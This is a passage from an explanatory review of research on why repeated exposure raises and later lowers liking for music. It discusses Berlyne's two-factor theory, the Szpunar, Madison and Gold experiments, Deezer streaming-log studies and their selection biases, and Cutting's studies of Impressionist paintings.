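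Participants liked the melodies they had heard 32 times more than the new ones. No other difference in liking was statistically significant, and the overall effect was barely significant (p = .048). Recognition improved clearly with each increase in exposure. Participants also rated the most familiar melodies about 0.15 seconds faster than the others, as one would expect if those melodies were easier to process.

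Activity in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex increased with the number of times participants had heard a melody. People use these areas to retrieve memories and hold information in mind, but nobody had yet asked the participants to remember anything. Green and colleagues concluded that memory plays a leading part in making people like music more when they hear it again.

The scans don't establish that. Familiar melodies could stir up memories without those memories causing the liking, and the same brain regions take part in many other tasks. The regions that responded to repetition also differed from those that were more active when participants liked a melody, which included the left insula and parts of the striatum, a region involved in reward. The study therefore doesn't show how the response to repetition leads to liking. It was also small, and the researchers did not correct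 for the many places in the brain they tested, which makes false positives more likely. They called for further evidence themselves.

Green and colleagues suggested that expectation might explain why repeated exposure increases liking. A listener who has heard a melody before can predict the next note and enjoy being right. They cited David Huron, who argued that the mere-exposure effect should be called a "prediction effect". Their own experiment did not measure expectation.

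### Does the effect weaken when people notice the repetition?

The explanations differ most usefully in what they predict for people who know that they have met an item many times.

| Explanation | Expected result when people notice the repetition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Processing fluency, credited to the item | Liking rises less | People put the ease down to repetition |
| Learned safety | Liking rises as usual | The contact was harmless whether or not people remember it |
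| Salience | Liking rises as much or more | Noticing an item helps it stand out |
| Perceptual learning | Liking rises as much or more | Learning depends on attention |

Only the fluency account clearly predicts a weaker effect when people notice the repetition, because it includes discounting. Some results support this prediction. Bornstein and D'Agostino found that repetition increased liking more for images shown for 5 milliseconds than for images shown for 500, although the longer showings may also have been duller. Reber and colleagues describe better evidence from Van den Bergh and Vrana. Liking rose over the first nine exposures. After 27, it had risen further if the pattern of repetition was hard to notice, but fallen if the pattern was obvious.

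Other results, including those of Van Dessel and colleagues, suggest the opposite. Green's participants best recognized the melodies they liked most. In *Mere exposure effect(s) in the context of explicit memory search*, Grybinas, Kantner and Dobbins (2019) considered it unclear what happens when people are actively deciding whether they have encountered an item before.

The fluency account might fit both sets of results. Norbert Schwarz, who co-wrote it, suggested that people discount ease only when its cause seems irrelevant to the item's merits. An experimenter's repetition is irrelevant to a pattern's merits, but symmetry is part of the pattern, so people can keep enjoying it after they notice it. Nobody had tested this idea when the account appeared in 2004. If it applies to songs, listeners might discount the ease of a tune when they think a radio station is pushing it, but not when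 they find it catchy.

Montoya and colleagues' meta-analysis was partly a test of the competing models, and they concluded that none fits all the data. Ease and safety can explain why liking rises and then levels off, but neither alone explains why it later falls. Daniel Berlyne's two-factor theory therefore adds boredom as a second process. Ease and safety also don't easily explain why a mixed series produces a larger gain than one in which every item is shown equally often. Salience explains that difference but not the gain from repeating a single item. The experiments with circles and grey shapes show that ease and salience can each raise liking without repetition, so the mere-exposure effect probably has several causes, whose importance varies with the material and how people encounter it.

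## When does repetition turn liking into boredom?

Daniel Berlyne explained the rise and fall of liking by two opposing processes. As people get to know an item, it seems less strange and they like it more, but they also grow bored with it. Liking rises at first because familiarity adds more than boredom takes away, then falls after enough exposures, when boredom has the larger effect. Szpunar and colleagues trace this two-factor theory to Berlyne's work in 1970 and Stang's in 1974. They equate the gain from familiarity with learned safety, the explanation that Zajonc preferred.

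Experimenters have found a rise in liking with repetition much more easily than a fall, which Szpunar and colleagues call elusive. In 1972 Zajonc and three colleagues showed people reproductions of artworks. Liking rose over the first five showings and then fell steadily. When they repeated the experiment with photographs of men and with nonsense syllables, liking rose and did not fall. In some other experiments people tired of the items after a few exposures, while in others they showed no sign of tiring after 80 or more.

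### Exposure and complexity

Research on this subject uses two easily confused graphs with the same humped shape. The first plots how much people like a single work against how many times they have been exposed to it. The second compares many works, plotting how much people like each one against its complexity, and the hump means that people like moderately complex works best. Psychologists call this second hump the Wundt curve, after Wilhelm Wundt, who in 1874 linked pleasure to moderate levels of arousal.

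People could prefer moderately complex songs and never tire of any of them, so evidence for the complexity curve is not evidence that liking rises and then falls with repetition. The complexity curve has a good deal of support in music. *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords* lists studies that found a preference for medium complexity in pop, classical music and jazz, and in Caribbean, African, Indian and Papua New Guinean music.

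Berlyne connected the two curves through what he called arousal potential, which is roughly how strongly a work stimulates a person. Complexity and unfamiliarity both raise it, and people like a moderate amount. Each exposure lowers it, so a work that starts with too much gradually reaches the right amount and then has too little. *Harmonic Structure Predicts the Enjoyment of Uplifting Trance Music* quotes Berlyne's prediction that people would dislike a novel and complex item less with each repetition, then come to enjoy it, and finally become indifferent to it.

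This connection gives the theory two further predictions. Liking for simple works should peak and decline after fewer exposures than liking for complex ones, because simple works start with less arousal potential. As listeners hear a set of works repeatedly, their favourites should also shift from the simpler works towards the more complex ones.

### Calculating the peak

The quadratic equation from the 2017 meta-analysis also shows where a hump peaks. With the minus sign written separately, it is

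L = a + bx − cx²,

where L is liking and x is either the number of exposures or the level of complexity. With exposure on the axis, one can read bx as the gain from familiarity and cx² as the cost of boredom, which starts small but grows faster.

Liking peaks where the slope of this curve, b − 2cx, is zero, so x = b/(2c). Suppose a song starts at 3 on a seven-point scale, with b = 0.1 and c = 0.0025. Liking then peaks after 0.1/0.005 = 20 plays, at 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. After 40 plays, the gain (bx) and the loss (cx²) are both 4 points, so liking is back at 3.

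An experimenter who stopped this song after ten plays would see liking climb to 3.75 without falling. The data might still bend slightly, and a fitted curve would then peak at 20 plays, beyond the range the experimenter had measured. A negative quadratic term is therefore evidence of a fall in liking only if the peak lies well inside the range of exposures people had. A good fit also doesn't prove that two processes are at work, since many causes could bend a curve.

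### How many music studies show a hump?

Montoya and colleagues found the inverted-U for visual material but not for sounds. They also found the inverted-U for exposures shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute. Music experiments often use excerpts lasting 15 seconds to a minute, so exposure length could partly explain the difference between pictures and sounds.

Chmiel and Schubert (2017), in *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They reviewed 57 studies of music preference from the previous 115 years and judged 50 compatible with the inverted-U, five mixed and two completely incompatible. But Gold, Pearce and colleagues, in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, cite the same review and count only 15 of the 57 studies as showing the effect.

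The two counts differ because Chmiel and Schubert use a "segmented" model. A study that covers only part of the range may show only part of the hump, so they also count a curve that only rises or only falls as compatible. Gold and colleagues count only studies that found the full shape. The review also combines studies of familiarity with studies of complexity, so neither number measures how often repetition made people tire of music.

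There is good reason to treat a study that finds only rising liking as showing part of a rise and fall. Szpunar and colleagues found about 20 published studies of repeated exposure to music from the preceding century, and only two had used more than 20 plays. One of those two found a small decline after 16 plays. If most experimenters stop early, most will see only a rise, even if listeners eventually tire of every song.

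However, the segmented model is much harder to refute. Suppose an experimenter measures liking at three exposure counts, and the results are pure chance. The three averages can come out in six equally likely orders. The middle average is highest in two of them, liking only rises in one, only falls in one, and dips in the middle in two. Chance alone would produce the full inverted-U a third of the time but satisfy the segmented model two-thirds of the time.

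The observed rate of 50 in 57, or 88%, is well above two-thirds, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The serious alternative to the two-factor theory is Zajonc's logarithmic curve, on which liking rises ever more slowly but never falls. A study in which liking only rises fits both theories equally well. To test the two-factor theory, researchers have to predict where liking will peak and then keep repeating the stimulus past that point.

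### Attentive and background listening

Szpunar and colleagues repeated the music more times than most studies and found a clear fall in liking. In their main experiment, 40 students heard 15-second excerpts from recordings of composers such as Bach, Mozart and Tchaikovsky. Each student heard six excerpts in random order, two of them twice, two eight times and two 32 times. Half the students listened closely, because they had to name the instrument playing the melody. The other half heard the music quietly in the left ear while a Stephen King story played in the right. They had to press buttons whenever the narrator said "the" or "and", and count every "but".

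Afterwards, everyone rated these excerpts and six new ones from 1 to 7. Among the attentive listeners, liking peaked at 4.65 for excerpts they had heard eight times. After 32 plays, it had dropped back to about the level of the new excerpts. Among the background listeners, liking rose with each increase in the number of plays, up to 32.

For the attentive listeners, two excerpts played 32 times each made up 64 of the 84 trials, so the same 30 seconds of music filled three-quarters of the session. That is more repetition than they would hear on even a very repetitive radio station.

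Two companion experiments used short sequences of notes instead of real music, and played them up to 64 times.

| Music | Students | Attentive listeners | Background listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestral excerpts | 40 | Liking rose, then fell to where it began | Liking rose |
| Short sequences on six instruments | 60 | Liking rose slightly, then fell slightly | Liking rose |
| Short sequences on piano | 50 | No change | Liking rose |

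The two-factor theory predicts that simple material becomes boring sooner. The results are roughly consistent with this, since liking peaked at four plays for the sequences on six instruments and at eight for the orchestral music. But the experimenters tested only a few play counts (4, 16 and 64 for the sequences), so the true peaks could be some way from those numbers. Also, although the overall curve for the sequences on six instruments was statistically significant, the drop after its peak was too small to be significant.

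The size of the fall is harder for the theory to explain. Attentive listeners' liking fell most for the richest music, while hearing a dull row of piano notes 64 times did not make them like it any less. Szpunar and colleagues suggest that liking has to rise a lot before it can fall a lot. They also propose that people enjoy rich music more as they learn its structure, and become bored once there is nothing left to learn. The piano notes offered little to learn.

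Background listeners may simply have been at an earlier point on the same curve. Their confidence in recognizing the orchestral excerpts stayed between 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, even after 32 plays, while attentive listeners had reached 6.55 after eight. If people learn less from 32 half-heard plays than from eight attentive ones, then under the two-factor theory the background listeners' liking should still have been rising. If so, they would eventually tire of the music too, but the experiment was too short to test this.

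### Forty excerpts a day for four weeks

In *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* (2017), Guy Madison and Gunilla Schiölde tried to make the inverted-U as likely as possible to appear under ordinary conditions. They chose instrumental passages of pop, rock, jazz and world music from their own record collections, and eight professional musicians rated 80 of these for complexity. The researchers kept 40, ten at each of four levels of complexity, lasting between 38 and 75 seconds.

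Fifteen adults aged 28 to 70 then listened to all 40 excerpts once a day, at home or in the car, for about four weeks. They rated how much they liked each excerpt at the 1st, 10th, 19th and 28th plays. According to their diaries, they mostly listened while doing chores, eating, reading or driving.

Liking rose by about the same amount at all four levels of complexity. For four of the 15 listeners, it declined slightly at the 19th or 28th play, almost always at the two simpler levels, which is consistent with the theory. None of these declines was statistically significant.

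The listeners also rated how dull each excerpt was, a more direct test of the theory's claim about boredom. They found the simplest music the dullest, so the ratings could detect differences in dullness. But 28 plays did not make any of the music seem significantly duller, and if anything made it seem less dull. Madison and Schiölde's results also did not support a commercial version of the theory, in which listeners quickly come to like simple songs and quickly tire of them, helping a record industry with plenty of new songs to sell.

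The study had no unrepeated music for comparison, because all 40 excerpts received the same number of plays. Listeners might therefore have given higher ratings over time for another reason, such as growing used to the rating scale or wanting to feel that four weeks of effort had been worthwhile. There were also few listeners, and they were interested enough in music to give it 40 minutes a day. How often they had listened to similar music before the study predicted their liking better than the number of plays did, which raises the separate question of how familiarity with a style affects liking.

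### Seven plays in one sitting

Gold and colleagues measured complexity with a computer model instead of asking musicians. The model was trained on 903 folk songs and hymn tunes to estimate how likely each note is to follow the notes before it. It used these probabilities to calculate two quantities for every melody.

- **Information content** measures how surprising a note is. It is −log₂(p), where p is the note's probability. A note with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of information, and one with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits.
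- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is before the note arrives. It is the information content that the model expects on average. If two notes are equally likely to come next, the entropy is 1 bit, and if eight are equally likely, it is 3 bits.

In the first study, 43 people heard 55 melodies of about 30 seconds each and rated them from 1 to 7. Gold and colleagues excluded any melody that a listener already knew. Ratings followed a humped curve against information content, a measure of how surprising a melody is. The curve's linear coefficient of −0.21 and squared coefficient of −0.09 put its peak about 1.2 standard deviations below the average information content. These listeners liked fairly predictable melodies best and disliked the very surprising ones.

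The drop at the simple end is less certain. When Gold and colleagues sorted the melodies into groups, listeners liked the moderately predictable and most predictable ones about equally if entropy was low, and preferred the most predictable if it was high. Gold and colleagues acknowledge that they had few very simple melodies, because they used real music and not scales or repeated notes. The curve bent downwards for 31 of the 43 listeners, but not for the other 12.

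In the second study, 27 new participants heard a list of 12 of the melodies seven times through, in a fixed order, with only a few seconds between melodies. They rated their liking continuously by holding down one of four keys. This time they liked melodies of average complexity most. Liking decreased from the first play to the seventh, with no initial rise.

Repetition lowered liking without changing which level of complexity people preferred. According to Berlyne's theory, preferences should have shifted towards the more surprising melodies as listeners learned them all. Madison and Schiölde had also found no such shift over 28 plays. Gold and colleagues suggest that knowing a particular melody and finding its patterns predictable affect liking in different ways. If so, repetition does not simply move a work along the complexity axis, and the link between Berlyne's two curves is doubtful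 even if each curve exists.

Later work supports the complexity curve but differs on its details. *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences* again found a preference for medium predictability when two large samples of people chose between melodies. But these people preferred larger surprises when a melody's entropy was high, whereas Gold and colleagues' listeners had preferred more predictable notes in such melodies.

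### Music that stays disliked

Berlyne's theory implies that a very strange piece should become more pleasant with repetition, because it starts with too much arousal potential. This doesn't seem to happen for some music. In *Emptying rooms*, Chmiel and Schubert (2018) played listeners a moderately unusual piece and an extreme one, once a week for three weeks. Only ratings of the moderately unusual piece fitted the inverted-U. For 32% of listeners, liking for the extreme piece stayed near the bottom of the scale throughout.

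Three plays might have been too few. *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference* (Chmiel and Schubert, 2019) provides a better test, in which 94 people heard five pieces ten times each over three weeks. Ratings of the two most unusual pieces stayed low throughout. One could argue that ten plays were also too few and that the pieces had not yet come near the hump, but if the theory can be saved that way, almost no result could count against it.

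In the same study, preference formed a hump when Chmiel and Schubert plotted it against complexity or unusualness, but it rose in a straight line with familiarity. Applying the segmented model, they described the straight line as consistent with "a segment of the inverted-U", but it is equally consistent with a plain mere-exposure effect.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in at least three ways that could affect whether people become bored.

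| Experiment | Plays per piece | Period | Attention | Ratings | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szpunar and colleagues, attentive listeners, orchestral music | Up to 32 | About 40 minutes | On the music | Once, afterwards | Rose, then fell |
| Szpunar and colleagues, background listeners, orchestral music | Up to 32 | About 30 minutes | On a story | Once, afterwards | Rose |
| Madison and Schiölde | 28 | About four weeks | Mostly on other activities | At four of the plays | Rose |
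| Gold and colleagues, second study | 7 | One session | On the music | During every play | Fell |

The amount of listening can't explain the differences. Madison and Schiölde's participants heard each excerpt for 18 to 35 minutes in total. Szpunar's attentive listeners tired of an excerpt after eight minutes, and Gold's after about three and a half.

Gold and Madison both favour spacing as the explanation. Gold and colleagues argue that when hours or days separate the plays, listeners have time to absorb what they heard, forget some details and recover from fatigue, so they can keep learning from the music. Madison and Schiölde point out that earlier studies often found a decline after playing the same short piece several times in one session. Spacing is a plausible explanation, but their own listeners also had the music on in the background. Szpunar's background listeners showed no decline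 either, even though they heard all 32 plays within half an hour. Madison and Schiölde's result could therefore be due to divided attention, spacing or both.

The evidence for attention is stronger, because Szpunar and colleagues compared attentive and background listeners within one experiment, with the same music and the same number of plays. However, the background listeners heard the music more quietly and in only one ear, so they may have missed parts of it.

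Madison and Schiölde also blame the fall in liking on artificial material, such as single lines of synthesized notes. Gold's melodies fit this explanation, as they were single lines on a synthesized flute. But in Szpunar's results, liking fell most for professional recordings of orchestral music and didn't fall for mechanical piano notes. Listeners may enjoy artificial music less from the start without tiring of it any faster.

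The timing of the ratings could matter as well, since liking tends to fall when people rate an item at every showing, an effect researchers call aesthetic fatigue. They may start looking for faults or get tired of judging. In *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, 40 students judged whether 40 photographs of buildings were beautiful, then judged them again after a two-minute break. Half the photographs were ordinary, and each of the others combined nine exposures into one ghostly image.

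The students called the photographs beautiful just as often on the second viewing as on the first. But the second viewing of the ordinary photographs produced a weaker electrical brain response of a kind that usually accompanies sustained attention, so the students may have begun to lose interest before their opinions changed. Two viewings are hardly enough to bore anyone, though, and the students may simply have been more tired by the second viewing, which always came later in the session.

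Rating at every play can't fully explain why liking falls. Szpunar's attentive listeners gave their ratings only once, at the end, and liking still fell. Montoya and colleagues also found the inverted U in experiments that collected ratings after all the exposures. By contrast, Madison and Schiölde's listeners rated the same music four times and liked it more each time. Repeated rating might still speed up boredom.

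Listeners are most likely to get bored when they pay close attention and hear many plays in a short time. Both studies in the table that found a fall in liking combined these conditions, which was not the case for either group whose liking only rose. None of these experiments tested attentive listening spread over several weeks, which would show whether spacing alone can prevent boredom.

### Recovery after a break

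If boredom is a kind of fatigue, it should fade when people stop listening. How far liking then recovers depends on how much of the gain from familiarity lasts through the break. In the invented example above, 40 plays add 4 points through familiarity and take away 4 through boredom, so the song is back at its original rating of 3. If a month without the song halves the boredom but leaves the familiarity intact, the rating becomes 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, above its peak of 4 during continuous play. If the break halves both, the rating is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, and liking has not recovered.

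If Szpunar and colleagues are right that people get bored because they have nothing left to learn from a piece, a break will help only once they have forgotten enough of it to learn some of it again. Because the details of an intricate piece are harder to remember, listeners might enjoy it again sooner than a catchy jingle.

The best available evidence is indirect. Bornstein's meta-analysis found a larger mere-exposure effect when some time passed between the exposures and the rating, as we would expect if boredom fades faster than familiarity. But the processing fluency account predicts the same result, because after a delay people are less likely to remember the repetition and so less likely to discount the ease of processing it produced. The larger effect therefore doesn't prove that anyone was bored.

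Szpunar's attentive listeners rated the music immediately after the last play, when any boredom would have been strongest, and Gold's listeners rated it while it was still playing. Neither group rated the music again days later, so the falls in liking could have been lasting changes of taste or could have disappeared by the next morning. A direct test would repeat a piece until people tired of it, then ask them about it again after a break.

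## Does liking rise and fall this way in everyday listening?

Streaming services log what people play outside experiments, over months. In logs from the French service Deezer, people become slightly more likely to keep listening to a new song over roughly the first ten exposures, then gradually less likely. This looks like the rise and fall of liking in some experiments. But the logs record listening rather than liking, and nobody assigned the number of plays.

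### New albums and classic albums

Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, looked for an inverted-U in the listening logs of Deezer, where they worked. They needed songs that listeners didn't already know, so they used the 124 tracks on seven albums released on 19 November 2021, ranging from French rap to R&B and international pop. Over the next two months, 125,000 users reached 40 exposures to at least one track. The researchers kept only each user's first 40 exposures to a track, which left more than nine million.

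An exposure counted as a listen if it lasted at least 30 seconds, the usual industry threshold for paying for a play. Anything shorter was a skip. The researchers then plotted the share of listens at each exposure, leaving out the first because people may play a new song once out of curiosity.

The share rose, peaked and slowly declined. The researchers fitted this curve, where x is the number of exposures:

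y* = 0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²

With b = 0.0048 and c = 0.0002, interest peaks at b/(2c) = 12 exposures.

The value y* stands for the listener's interest, which the logs don't show directly. A probit model converts it into the probability of a listen by taking the share of a standard bell curve that lies below y*. An interest of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and greater interest always gives a higher probability, so interest and probability peak at the same exposure.

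| Exposure | Fitted interest, y* | Probability of a listen |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.804 | 78.9% |
| 12th | 0.824 | 79.5% |
| 40th | 0.667 | 74.8% |

The fitted rise is less than one percentage point, and the fall after it is nearly five. These listeners were already playing the songs almost 80% of the time, so they had little room to become keener. Sguerra and colleagues thought most of the listeners were fans of the artists. They also noted that the data are not symmetrical around the peak, so a quadratic can't fully match them. The real rise may therefore differ from the fitted one. The coefficients were statistically significant, but even a tiny difference would be significant with nine million exposures.

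For comparison, the researchers looked at 360 songs from 30 classic rock albums, including *Let It Be*, *Dark Side of the Moon* and *Nevermind*, which about 19,000 users streamed during the same two months. This time the share of listens only fell. The same model put the peak at about −32 exposures, an impossible number of plays, which means the curve was already falling at the first logged exposure. Most of these users had probably known the songs for years, so they had little left to gain from familiarity.

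That explanation fits Berlyne's two-factor theory, but the two sets of albums differed in other ways. A new album gets publicity, and friends talk about it. Some of that excitement would have faded by a user's 30th exposure, even if repetition had no effect.

The curve also varied with the song and the listener. Four tracks from Adele's album *30* peaked at different numbers of exposures. Among users aged 21 or under, the share of listens started lower than among older users, then rose and fell more steeply. Stat Significant's *Which Songs Do We Replay the Most?*, a newsletter analysis, found a similar age difference on the internet radio service AccuRadio, where younger listeners both repeated and skipped songs more often.

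### Learning and forgetting a song

Their next study, *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023), included people who had played a song less often. It used tracks released in August 2022 and logs up to December, covering about 52,000 users, 13,700 tracks and 4.7 million exposures. It also defined a listen more strictly, as playing more than 80% of the track.

They divided the pairs of users and songs into four groups by total number of exposures: 5–16, 17–27, 28–38 and 39–50. In all four groups, users listened to about 62% of songs at the first exposure. This share then only declined in the group with the fewest exposures. In the other three it rose and then fell, peaking higher in groups with more exposures.

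The researchers then built a model, also called Ex2Vec, to predict whether a user would listen to a song the next time it came up. The model places users and songs in an abstract space. The distance between a user and a song represents how unfamiliar or complex the song is to that user. Each listen shortens the distance, and the effect of that listen fades with time:

distance now = starting distance − λ · Σ 1/√(t + c)

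The sum covers all past listens, t is the time since each one, λ sets how much a listen matters, and c keeps very recent listens from having an enormous effect. The distance can't fall below zero. If t is in hours and c is 3, a listen one hour ago adds 1/√4 = 0.5 to the sum, and one 97 hours ago adds 1/√100 = 0.1. Five listens about four days ago therefore count as much as one listen an hour ago.

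Interest is a quadratic function of this distance and, as in Berlyne's theory, peaks when the distance is moderate. Repetition therefore raises interest in an unfamiliar song but lowers it in a familiar one. If the user stops playing a song, they gradually forget it and the distance grows again. The model implies that people can enjoy an overplayed song again after a break.

The researchers tested Ex2Vec on pairs of users and songs withheld from training, using it to predict whether the user listened or skipped at each exposure. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for listens and for skips, was 64.3%, compared with 50% for guessing and 59.9% for the best rival method, which predicted that users would do whatever they had done last time. This doesn't confirm the model's account of learning and boredom, because Ex2Vec also estimated how keen each user was in general and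 how popular each song was, and none of the four rival methods was a version of Ex2Vec without the hump. The researchers also didn't separately test whether interest recovers after a break.

### Who stays in the data

On a streaming service, people who like a song play it more. Recommendations can strengthen this link, because they depend partly on what a user has played before. *Follow the guides* (2021) sorted about 51 million Deezer plays by whether the user, an editor or an algorithm had chosen the music. The 2022 and 2023 studies didn't separate plays this way. If the users in the 2022 study were fans, they probably chose most of the plays themselves, but recommended plays wouldn't be random either.

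The way researchers select listeners can also create a hump. The 2022 study's data left out anyone who lost interest after 15 plays, so the peak at 12 describes only people who would reach 40 exposures within two months. Typical listeners may tire sooner. Grouping people by their total exposures causes a different problem. Interest fell from the start among people who heard a song only 5 to 16 times, which is unsurprising because they were never far from dropping it.

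An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a listener flips a coin whenever a song comes up, playing it in full on heads and skipping it on tails. After two skips in a row, the listener drops the song for good. The coin never changes, so neither does the listener's interest. Among songs that last exactly 20 exposures, the results look like this:

| Exposures | Share played in full |
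|---|---|
| 1st | 62% |
| 2nd to 16th | 73% |
| 17th to 20th | 40% |

To last that long, a song has to avoid two skips in a row. A skip at the first exposure only has to be followed by a full play, but a later skip must have a full play on each side, so skips are rarer in the middle. The share of full plays then falls because every song's run ends with two skips. In this example the rise is over by the second exposure, so it can't explain a peak at 12. The fall is a bigger concern because it looks exactly like what boredom would produce.

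Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016), in *Modeling User Consumption Sequences*, found this problem in real data. Very few items stayed in use for a long time, and the gaps between uses grew longer before people abandoned an item, as if they were getting bored. But a simple model without boredom predicted both patterns. The researchers suggested that looking only at abandoned items could be enough to make boredom appear to grow. The researchers in the 2023 Deezer study also reported that gaps grew longer towards the end, and interpreted this as satiation.

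Repetition can also lead to more repetition without any change in liking. In *The Dynamics of Repeat Consumption*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2014) compared three models of what people return to, using data such as YouTube views, map searches and location check-ins.

- In the quality model, each item has a fixed score, and people choose items in proportion to their scores.
- In the recency model, people copy one of their own earlier choices, and are more likely to copy a recent one.
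- The hybrid model combines the two.

The hybrid model predicted choices best, but the recency model came close and beat the quality model. In the recency model, someone who happens to play a song three times this week is likely to play it next week, even if they like it no more than before. The researchers reported on a conference slide that they found "no evidence of satiation" in their data. But much of the data had nothing to do with music, and all of it is more than a decade old.

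### Newer logs

*Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent Deezer study of the curve. It used logs from January 2022 to May 2023, covering about 11 million exposures, 40,600 users and 12,500 tracks. The researchers again counted 30 seconds as a listen, but they didn't require 40 exposures. The chance of a listen still rose and then fell, peaking after about ten plays.

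Finding a similar peak under a different selection rule makes the pattern more credible, because two different biases would otherwise have had to produce nearly the same result. This study has the opposite weakness to the 2022 study, because people leave the data when they stop playing a song. If those who dislike a song leave first, the average rises even though nobody has come to like it more. The 2022 study avoided this by following the same people through all 40 exposures. Neither rule gives a fair picture of everyone who heard a song.

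The 2025 study also shows that heavy repetition is rare. Before sampling, the median user-song pair had one play, and only 1% of pairs had more than 57. Heavily repeated pairs can still account for a large share of all listening. *Project Qualia* (2026) analysed plays recorded by Last.fm, a service that tracks its members' listening. It first removed immediate repeats of the same track, which made up 20.1% of plays, then limited each user to 30 plays of any one track, which removed 39.6% of the rest. Fans who play a song dozens of times are therefore a poor guide to how most people react to it, but they matter a great deal to a service that counts plays.

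People also return to known songs when they choose for themselves. In *Beyond the past*, Tran, Sguerra and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 900 million Deezer plays from more than four million users, leaving out anything an algorithm had suggested. In the test sessions, users had played about 84% of the tracks before. The data covered only the 50,000 most popular tracks, so the figure for all music could differ.

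### Playing a song without liking it more

Playing a song for 30 seconds, or even to the end, is weak evidence that the listener likes it. Someone may leave a dull song on while cooking, or skip a favourite because they heard it an hour ago. In the 2025 Deezer study, people were especially likely to replay a song about 24 hours after they last listened to it, which may reflect a daily routine as much as enthusiasm.

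The marketing researchers Morgan Ward, Joseph Goodman and Julie Irwin tested more directly whether people choose the music they like. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *We don’t like unfamiliar music, even though we claim we do*, people in their pilot study claimed to want more novelty, but their choices suggested otherwise. In one of the main studies, participants rated songs for familiarity and liking. When they then chose between a familiar song and an unfamiliar one, they tended to choose the familiar one.

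*The Undying Radio*, an account from Ward's university, SMU, adds that familiarity predicted people's choices beyond what liking did, even when they would have to listen to what they chose. The preference for familiar music was stronger when they were busy with something demanding. People were also more likely to choose songs they were tired of, perhaps because people tire only of songs they know well.

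This 2014 research doesn't prove that repetition caused the choices, since people also tend to know the songs they have always liked. But it suggests that people can keep playing a song after they have begun to like it less. If so, listening that peaks at 10 or 12 exposures could peak later than liking does.

Some newer logs record liking separately from plays. *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) contains 11 months of data from one million users of Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service. It records how much of each track people played, whether they pressed "like" or "dislike", and whether the service had recommended the track. Recommendations led to 48.7% of plays, so researchers can't assume that users chose nearly everything they heard. Researchers could use the data to test whether people tire more slowly of songs they choose than of songs the service picks. But there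 was only one like for every 52 plays, far too few to follow how a listener's liking changes from one play to the next.

### Assigning the number of plays

In *Practical Evaluation of Repeated Recommendations in Personalized Music Discovery*, Manolovitz and Ogihara (2020) came closer to an experiment. For each of 19 users, they spread 30 songs that Spotify had recommended to that user across six weekly playlists. Ten of the songs appeared once, ten twice and ten three times.

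Among the songs that users heard more than once, ratings rose for 73, fell for 43 and stayed the same for 263. Users could only mark a song as liked, neutral or disliked, so smaller changes wouldn't have shown. Of the 116 songs first rated neutral, 37% ended up liked and 17% disliked. A month later, users were more likely to say they had gone back to songs from the repeated groups. They had also forgotten fewer of those songs, so they may have gone back because they remembered the songs rather than because they liked them more.

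The researchers ranked each list by the user's first ratings and repeated the songs in first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth place, rather than choosing them at random. This kept the groups similar, but each repeated song started with a rating at least as high as that of the unrepeated song ranked just below it. Three plays are also too few to show whether listeners would get bored.

A streaming service could run a better test by randomly assigning new songs to appear 0, 3, 12 or 40 times in each user's mixes. Each number of appearances would then have the same mix of fans and indifferent listeners, and liking a song could no longer cause the service to play it more. Researchers would have to compare songs by the number of plays assigned, including skipped plays, because dropping skipped songs would bring the selection problem back. They would also need to ask users how much they liked each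 song, but only once in case repeated rating causes boredom. If liking peaked at 12 assigned plays and was lower at 40, repetition itself would be the cause. If liking kept rising while people skipped the song more often, the fall in the Deezer logs would not mean that listeners had come to like songs less.

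## Does repetition raise liking for poor work as well as good?

The psychologist James Cutting found that students liked lesser-known Impressionist paintings more after seeing them repeatedly. When a group of philosophers tried something similar with pictures by Thomas Kinkade, which some critics consider kitsch, students liked them less. The philosophers compared only two painters, who differed in much more than quality, so these results are weak evidence that repetition helps good art and harms bad art.

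### Cutting's matched paintings

Cutting's six studies, published in 2003, started from the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a wealthy Impressionist who bought his friends' work and left it to the French state when he died in 1894. Cutting paired 66 pictures from this collection with 66 others, each by the same artist, similar in style and subject, and from roughly the same date. For example, he paired one of Monet's paintings of the Saint-Lazare railway station with another.

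Cutting and an assistant spent 20 months searching perhaps 6,000 books in Cornell University's libraries to estimate how often people would have come across each picture. They found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures in 980 books. Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times, while half the pictures appeared 16 times or fewer. Students would never have opened most of these books, so the counts are only a rough guide to what they had seen on posters, calendars and museum walls.

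In the first study, students saw each pair for about eight seconds and chose the picture they liked better. They tended to choose the one that appeared in more books, and this preference grew with the difference in logarithmic counts (a correlation of .54). They said they recognized fewer than 3% of the pictures, so they were rarely just picking the one they remembered. Students who had taken art history showed the same preference as those who hadn't.

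| Who chose | People | Pairs | More-reproduced picture chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 166 | 66 | 59% |
| Faculty and graduate students | 19 | 25 | 57% |
| Children aged 6 to 9 | 63 | 24 | 51% |
| Students, a year later | 112 | 25 | 58% |
| Students, after seeing the less-reproduced pictures more often in class | 116 | 51 | 48% |

Cutting also checked two other possible causes. The 112 students judged which picture in each pair was more complex, and another 21 students rated how typical each picture was of Impressionism. Neither judgement predicted which pictures people preferred.

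### Exposure or quality?

These correlations have the same weakness as Zajonc's correlations for flowers and vegetables. Editors may reproduce the better paintings more often, and viewers may prefer them because they are better. Matching the pairs by artist, date and subject doesn't rule this out, since Renoir could paint two parties in the same decade and paint one better than the other. Several of Cutting's colleagues suggested that viewers were choosing the better picture. Cutting didn't believe it, and the studies with children and in the classroom give some evidence on whether he was right.

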